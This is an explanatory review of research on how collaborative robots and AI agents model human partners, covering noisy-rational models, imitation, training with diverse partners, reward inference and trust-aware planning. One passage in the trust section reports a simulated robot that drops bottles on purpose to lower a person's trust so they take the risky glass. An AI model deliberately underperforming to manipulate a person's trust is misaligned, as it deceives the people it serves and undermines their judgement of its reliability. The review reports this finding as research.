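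The gain must have come from practising with more varied or more realistic partners, not from learning the partner's habits during play. Agents without memory cannot learn a partner's habits, yet they scored about the same as agents that could remember the partner's earlier actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory were harder to train, so a better training method might still let them make use of the partner's habits.

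*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change to the noisy-rational model by letting the rationality coefficient, which sets the amount of noise, vary from state to state. This could describe a cook who moves reliably through an empty kitchen but makes mistakes in a crowded one. But the 50 per cent limit still applies in every state as long as the coefficient never falls below zero.

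### What a theory can do without data

A model trained by imitation has to learn from examples what a theory-based model assumes from the start. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in a simulated driving task. A robot car must pass two trucks that block the middle and right lanes of a three-lane road. Its best move is to merge into the left lane ahead of another car, whose driver will slow down to make room. The other driver was a program, so the study had no human participants.

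The theory-based robot assumed that the driver maximises a reward made up of features such as forward progress, staying in lane and keeping away from other cars. It learned only how much weight the driver gave each feature. The other robot trained a neural network to predict the driver's actions without assuming any goals. Both robots started with recordings of the driver alone on the road.

The theory-based robot merged ahead of the driver from the beginning. It already modeled the driver as wanting to avoid collisions, which implies that the driver will brake when another car moves in front. The network's training data contained no examples of the driver reacting to anyone, so the network predicted no reaction and the robot using it waited for the driver to pass.

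More data did not necessarily solve this problem. When the robot car kept a constant speed, the recordings contained only mild reactions from the driver. When the robot collected its own data, it kept letting the driver pass, so the data never showed that the driver would make room. The network matched the theory-based model only after the researchers gave it examples from a robot that already had the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. In the experiments with monetary gambles, flexible networks had also needed plenty of data to outperform prospect theory.

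Swamy and colleagues also changed the simulated driver in eight ways so that the theory no longer described it correctly. For example, one driver had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one panicked when another car came up close behind. The theory-based robot still did better at first. With enough data, the network matched it for most of the drivers but did not surpass it. Among models trained on the original driver, those based on the theory also tended to transfer better to the changed drivers.

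These results give little evidence about whether modelling blind spots or short-sightedness helps, even though the theory-based robot coped without modelling either. The short-sighted and panicking drivers went more slowly, which made merging easier. With the most aggressive driver, the robot did well partly because its prediction was wrong in a way that helped. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough of the right data would usually perform better eventually. Their clearest finding is that a robot needs less data if it knows roughly what a person wants, and the noisy-rational model includes that knowledge too.

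### Choosing a human model for a building assistant

Developers can also combine imitation with a theory of what people want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this for an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint but the assistant does not, so it must infer the plan from what the person builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, too many for the assistant to consider one by one.

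The researchers compared eight models of the person. Two were trained only to earn reward, and one of these approximates noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people, who had played 18 games in total. The other three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with a search for rewarding actions. The results below are for the two reward-based models and for the versions of the other methods that used all the recordings. The prediction error is the average negative log-likelihood of people's actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

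| Model of the person | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people did. The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors added up. The combined model predicted almost as well and built at nearly the same pace as people. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant in simulation with all eight. The combined models generally produced the best assistants, and the two reward-based models produced the worst.

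The noisy-rational model with an error of 12.23 was not fitted to people. The game has about 20,000 possible actions, and a model that gave each the same probability would have an error of about 9.9 (with natural logarithms, the usual choice). A noisy-rational model can match this by setting θ to zero, so a fitted one would have done at least as well. The model in the table gave far too much probability to efficient building. The comparison shows that a nearly perfect builder is a poor model of a person, but a noisy-rational model with a fitted θ might have produced a better assistant.

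Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant trained with the combined model on 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times: alone, with this assistant, with a second AI assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants, who were not told which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
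|---|---|
| Trained with the combined human model | 3.1 |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the first assistant than alone (p < .05 on a one-sided test). Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

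People in the study found this assistant helpful, but the study doesn't show how much its human model contributed. The two AI assistants differed in how they learned to help as well as in their human models, and no participant worked with an assistant trained on the noisy-rational model or on imitation alone.

### Practising with many artificial partners

Another approach is to train an agent with a varied group of artificial partners instead of human recordings, in the hope that a real person will resemble at least some of them. A common method, called fictitious co-play, includes partners saved early in their own training, so that the agent also practises with less skilled ones.

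The agent can still fail if all its training partners want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where making onion soup leads to a higher score. A person who dislikes onions may cook only tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomatoes, which made a worthless soup. The proposed remedy is to train with partners who have many different preferences, even ones that lower the score. "Biased" here means having preferences that differ from the game's reward, so the method covers systematic deviations without tracing them to a cause such as short-sightedness.

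The partners can also differ in their conventions, such as which way they go round a corridor. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained for this variety, along with three others, with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, that agent was the only one of the four to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner (p = .045).

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained several agents by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens and saved copies of each at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then practised with these saved copies. It also had to predict how the kitchen would look one step later, which is difficult without anticipating the partner's next action.

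In the user study, 73 online participants played Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with six different agents in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher on average than the other five, including the one trained for varied conventions. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had not trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

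The researchers could tell from the agent's internal state how skilled its artificial partner was. In one situation, the agent put its last onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, leaving the partner to fill the other one. With a less skilled partner, it took the onion to the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would be cooked. With human partners, its estimate of skill loosely matched how experienced they said they were. The agent thus seems to learn how well someone plays, but an estimate of skill does not show whether a weak player plans badly, fails to notice things or is slow with the keys.

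With more than two players, the agent also has to fit in with how its human teammates work together. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained an agent for teams of three. Their method creates varied artificial teams and rewards actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. The agent then learns to recognise which of these teams the current game resembles, and to move play towards the patterns of the more successful teams. They tested it with 30 people, two to a team with the agent, and report better team performance than with competing methods.

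Neither of these 2026 studies isolates a named bias, because neither includes an agent trained with a noisy-rational partner or with a partner that has one specific limitation. Both compare complete training methods by team performance, and Zhang and colleagues add user ratings. To test whether naming a bias helps, researchers could train the same agent twice, using partner groups of equal size and skill. One group would make random errors, and the other would make errors of one kind, such as planning only the next step. If people then scored higher with the second agent, the difference would come from the structure of the errors and not from the variety of partners.

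## When does a better prediction make a better teammate?

The Minecraft model that best predicted people's next actions did not produce the best building assistant. A more accurate prediction helps a team only if it changes what the robot does and the new action turns out better.

### Reaching, guessing or waiting

Suppose 75 per cent of people want the stable tower, as in the laboratory trials of Kwon and colleagues. Each tower starts with a different cup. The person takes the cup that starts their tower, and the arm should take the other one. If both reach for the same cup, they clash and lose ten seconds. This example simplifies the real task, in which the person and the arm built one tower together.

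| What the arm does | Chance of a clash | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches at once, expecting the unstable tower | 75% | 7.5 seconds |
| Reaches at once for a random cup | 50% | 5 seconds |
| Reaches at once, expecting the stable tower | 25% | 2.5 seconds |
| Waits until it can see the person's choice | 0% | The length of the wait |

Replacing the wrong forecast with the right one saves five seconds. Having the arm pick at random instead of using the wrong forecast saves 2.5 seconds, so half of the saving comes from dropping the wrong forecast.

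The arm should wait if the wait is shorter than the expected delay from reaching. If the arm assigns probability p to the tower it prepares for, and a clash delays the task by L seconds, it should wait up to (1 − p)L seconds. With L = 10, an arm that correctly assigns the stable tower a probability of 75 per cent should wait up to 2.5 seconds, and one that considers both towers equally likely should wait up to five. An arm that assigns almost all the probability to the unstable tower will hardly wait, although any wait shorter than 7.5 seconds would help because the true chance of a clash is 75 per cent.

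A better forecast saves less time when the arm can wait. If waiting takes one second, the informed arm and the indifferent arm both wait, so the forecast saves no time. If waiting takes three seconds, the indifferent arm waits and the informed arm reaches, which saves half a second on average. The forecast saves the full 2.5 seconds only when waiting takes five seconds or more.

These figures assume that both kinds of clash cause the same delay and that both cups are equally useful to the arm. If a clash instead wastes 20 seconds with someone building the unstable tower and five seconds with someone building the stable one, preparing for the stable tower loses 5 seconds on average (a quarter of 20), and preparing for the unstable one loses 3.75 (three-quarters of five). An arm that cannot wait should then prepare for the unstable tower, even though most people build the stable one, until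 the probability of the stable tower passes 80 per cent. Improving the forecast from 50 to 75 per cent would not change what the arm does, because both values are below that threshold.

The yellow-light survey is a more extreme case. Even with a perfect forecast, in the version where the most participants stopped, an autonomous car that turned would have a one-in-five chance of entering the path of someone who accelerates. A careful car should wait, as it should with a 50-50 forecast, so the risk-aware model's better score in that survey would not have changed the car's decision.

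Designers could therefore score a human model by the delays and collisions its forecasts cause, as well as by log-likelihood. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) makes a similar proposal for software that advises people, who then either accept the advice or solve the task themselves. On real-world datasets, the most accurate system did not always give the highest expected team performance, and training for the team's expected utility improved that performance. The paper studied the accuracy of advice rather than forecasts of what a partner will do.

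### The price of a wrong model

A structured model can assign a higher probability to a wrong prediction than a noisy-rational model does. With the textbook parameters and θ = 1, prospect theory predicts the unstable tower with 85 per cent probability, more than the noisy-rational model does. An arm using those parameters would clash with three people in four, and would wait only if waiting took less than 1.5 seconds.

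Most research on wrong human models concerns a different use of them, in which the robot infers what a person wants from their actions. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this entirely in simulation, partly because researchers cannot observe a real person's true reward. Each simulated person planned with one alteration to the standard calculation, such as caring too little about the future or overestimating the chance of good outcomes. In the simplest worlds, the robot watched up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to judge which of 64 possible rewards the person was pursuing.

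When the robot wrongly assumed the person's errors were random, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. With 64 equally likely rewards, ignoring the behaviour leaves the true reward with a probability of 1.6 per cent, and a wrong inference may lower that to 0.1 per cent. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to one reward because they do not plan far enough ahead to consider the other. Under the noisy-rational model, this is evidence that the chosen reward is worth about as much as the other, or more.

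In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. The same was true when the robot confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and valuing rewards less the later they come. These results favour structured models, but each simulated person had a single bias that the researchers had specified. Real people have several biases at once, and a robot's designers may not know which ones.

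A robot that correctly models a person's bias can learn more about their reward from biased behaviour than it would from rational behaviour. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward settings, so the robot learned almost nothing about which setting applied. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and watching this driver removed about half of the robot's uncertainty. In tests on small random worlds, the only bias that was never more informative than rational behaviour was a version of prospect theory that distorted the rewards but not the probabilities.

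Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong a model of a person can be before reward inference fails. They first show, discouragingly, that when actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a joystick, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the robot's model and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof relies on behaviour that differs from the model only at the exact actions the robot recorded, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

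Their second result rules out such abrupt changes. Roughly, it requires that as one reward rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Then

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c is larger when behaviour points more sharply to one reward. Because the error is squared, a model with a quarter of the divergence has half the maximum error. The formula sets only a ceiling, so it does not guarantee that every improvement in the model will reduce the actual error. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that breaks the requirement.

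In their experiments, however, errors were smaller when the models were better. Most of the experiments used simulated biases, but one used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate these players and gave the robot a mixture of that model and a near-perfect player. As the imitation's share of the mixture rose, the robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved. Each increase made the robot's model more like the real players, whereas a designer who adds a bias to a model may make it less accurate.

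*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen when a robot acts on a wrong model. It simulates a player who faces four slot machines with unknown odds for 50 rounds. Each round, the player suggests a machine and the robot decides which one to play. Only the player sees whether it pays out. The robot must infer the best machine from the player's suggestions, so it needs a model of how the player learns.

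The table shows how much the robot's help changed winnings on average. The noise model describes someone who already knows the best machine and occasionally picks at random, which is a simpler form of noise than the exponential formula.

| Simulated player's strategy | Correct model | Robot assumes the first strategy | Robot assumes a near-optimal learner | Robot assumes noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
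| Play the best machine so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Play each machine as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Favour machines that are promising or little tried, with noise | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |

Assuming noise made the robot's help harmful for three of the four players. Assuming a near-optimal learner was worse than assuming noise for three of the four, even though that model accounts for the player's learning. Assuming the first strategy helped all four. Designers should therefore check how a structured model performs with people it does not describe before choosing it.

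### Skilled partners and trusted robots

In the same simulations, the player who did worse alone sometimes made the better teammate. A player who stays after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone, because they leave even the best machine after every loss. This player's regret, the winnings lost compared with always playing the best machine, was about 7.3 alone. With a robot given the player's strategy, regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. The near-optimal learner's regret rose slightly with help, to about 3.9, because the training found only an approximate solution for the robot.

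The weaker player helped the robot more because that player suggested the same machine again after a payout and switched otherwise. Every suggestion therefore revealed the last result, and the robot could do the learning itself. Chan and colleagues did not test this with people, who might change their strategy once a robot started overruling them.

Trust can also part from performance. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot that clears three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. Stepping in earns nothing. If the person lets the robot continue, the team scores as follows:

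| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 |

The person lets the robot continue with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for a drop)])),

where b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed. This is the noisy-rational formula for two options with θ = 1. At b = 0.6, the person lets the robot take the glass 14 per cent of the time, and at b = 0.9, 86 per cent of the time. For a bottle, the same change in belief raises the probability only from 65 to 71 per cent.

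One robot assumed that b stayed fixed for each object, while the other assumed that b rose and fell with trust, which depended on the robot's record. The study compared a structured model with a noisy-rational baseline, which few of the user studies on structured models do. Modeling trust raised the log-likelihood only from −156.4 to −153.4, on the same choices that the researchers used to fit both models.

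This small improvement changed the robot's plan. The trust-aware robot cleared the bottles first and left the glass until people had seen it succeed, while the baseline robot started with the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher, both among 201 people who watched videos online (p = .006) and among 20 people who worked with a real robot in the laboratory (p = .004). People working with the trust-aware robot also stepped in to save the glass less often, by 31 per cent online and 71 per cent in the laboratory.

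However, the baseline had little reason to begin with the glass. If b never changes, the order of the objects matters only because the planner discounted each later step by 1 per cent, so leaving the glass until last would have reduced the glass's value by about 4 per cent. A simple rule to start with the safest objects would have produced much the same plan without a model of trust.

One team did much better, but average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the ratings alone would not have shown the improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more, so the baseline robot gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it lift the glass at the start.

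The robots in these experiments never dropped anything, but in a further simulation the robot dropped the glass nine times in ten, so letting it try lost 7.8 points on average. This robot could also fail on purpose. When it planned for the highest score, it first reached for the can to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, it dropped the bottles on purpose so that the person would trust it less and take the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The difference comes from the fitted model of human behaviour, and no participant worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

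### Cheaper alternatives to a richer model

The arm in that study could not speak, but a robot that could say "I often drop glasses" would not need to drop bottles to show it. Asking or telling a partner can replace much of the prediction. Suppose the cup-stacking arm asks which tower the person wants, the question takes 1.5 seconds, and 5 per cent of answers are wrong. The average delay is then 2 seconds, compared with 2.5 for an arm that plans for the majority. If the person builds ten towers and keeps to one answer, the question could take almost 20 seconds and still save time.

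There is little evidence that it helps to have the robot ask. Its reach for the can serves as a question without words, but this has been tested only with simulated people. People may also dislike a robot that tests them. In the handover study by Bestick and colleagues, four of five participants preferred the robot that prioritized their comfort over gathering information.

The closest evidence on waiting comes from a version of the slot-machine game in which the robot either plays a machine or watches the player choose. The robot learned to try the machines first, so that the player could see how they paid, then to watch, and finally to play the machine that the player seemed to favour. This helped three of the four simulated learners. A robot that assumed the player chose noisily still did more harm than good in almost every case, so the robot needed a suitable model even when it could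 watch. In cup stacking, the person's hand shows which cup they want, so a robot arm that waits can assume much less about how the person chooses.

A robot can also keep the noisy-rational model and lower its coefficient, θ, when its predictions fail. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat θ as a measure of how far the robot should trust the model, rather than of how rational the person is. The robot considers about ten values of θ and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each movement. Older movements gradually count for less, so the robot can regain confidence in the model.

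For example, suppose a person can walk straight on or turn aside. Under a high θ, the probability of walking straight on is 95 per cent, and under a low θ it is 50 per cent. If the robot initially gives the two values equal probability, it predicts straight on with 72.5 per cent probability. After the person turns aside once, the probability of the high θ falls to 9 per cent, and the predicted probability of straight on falls to 54 per cent. The robot now allows for both directions and keeps further away, without needing a model of why the person turned.

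The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same room. They compared the adaptive drone with one whose θ stayed at 0.05 and another whose θ stayed at 10.

| What the drone did not know | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| The person had to avoid spilled coffee | Larger with adaptive θ | Shorter with adaptive θ |
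| The person would walk to an unlisted goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive θ |

The adaptive drone lost little when the model was right and gained when the model was wrong. But the recorded people could not react to the drone, and nobody rated it. The two fixed values of θ were also extremes, so a well-chosen fixed value might have come closer to the adaptive drone's performance.

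Safer planning can also reduce the harm from poor predictions. Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues (2025) combined learned forecasts of body movement with a planner that has theoretical safety guarantees in *HumanHalo*. They report that their drone stayed safe without excessive caution when the forecasts were imperfect, both in simulations with recorded human movement and in the real world.

Lowering θ could replace the cup-stacking arm's confident wrong forecast with one that favors no option, but it could not produce the right forecast. The arm would also need to observe some failed forecasts before lowering θ, so it would probably still reach for the wrong cup with its first partner.
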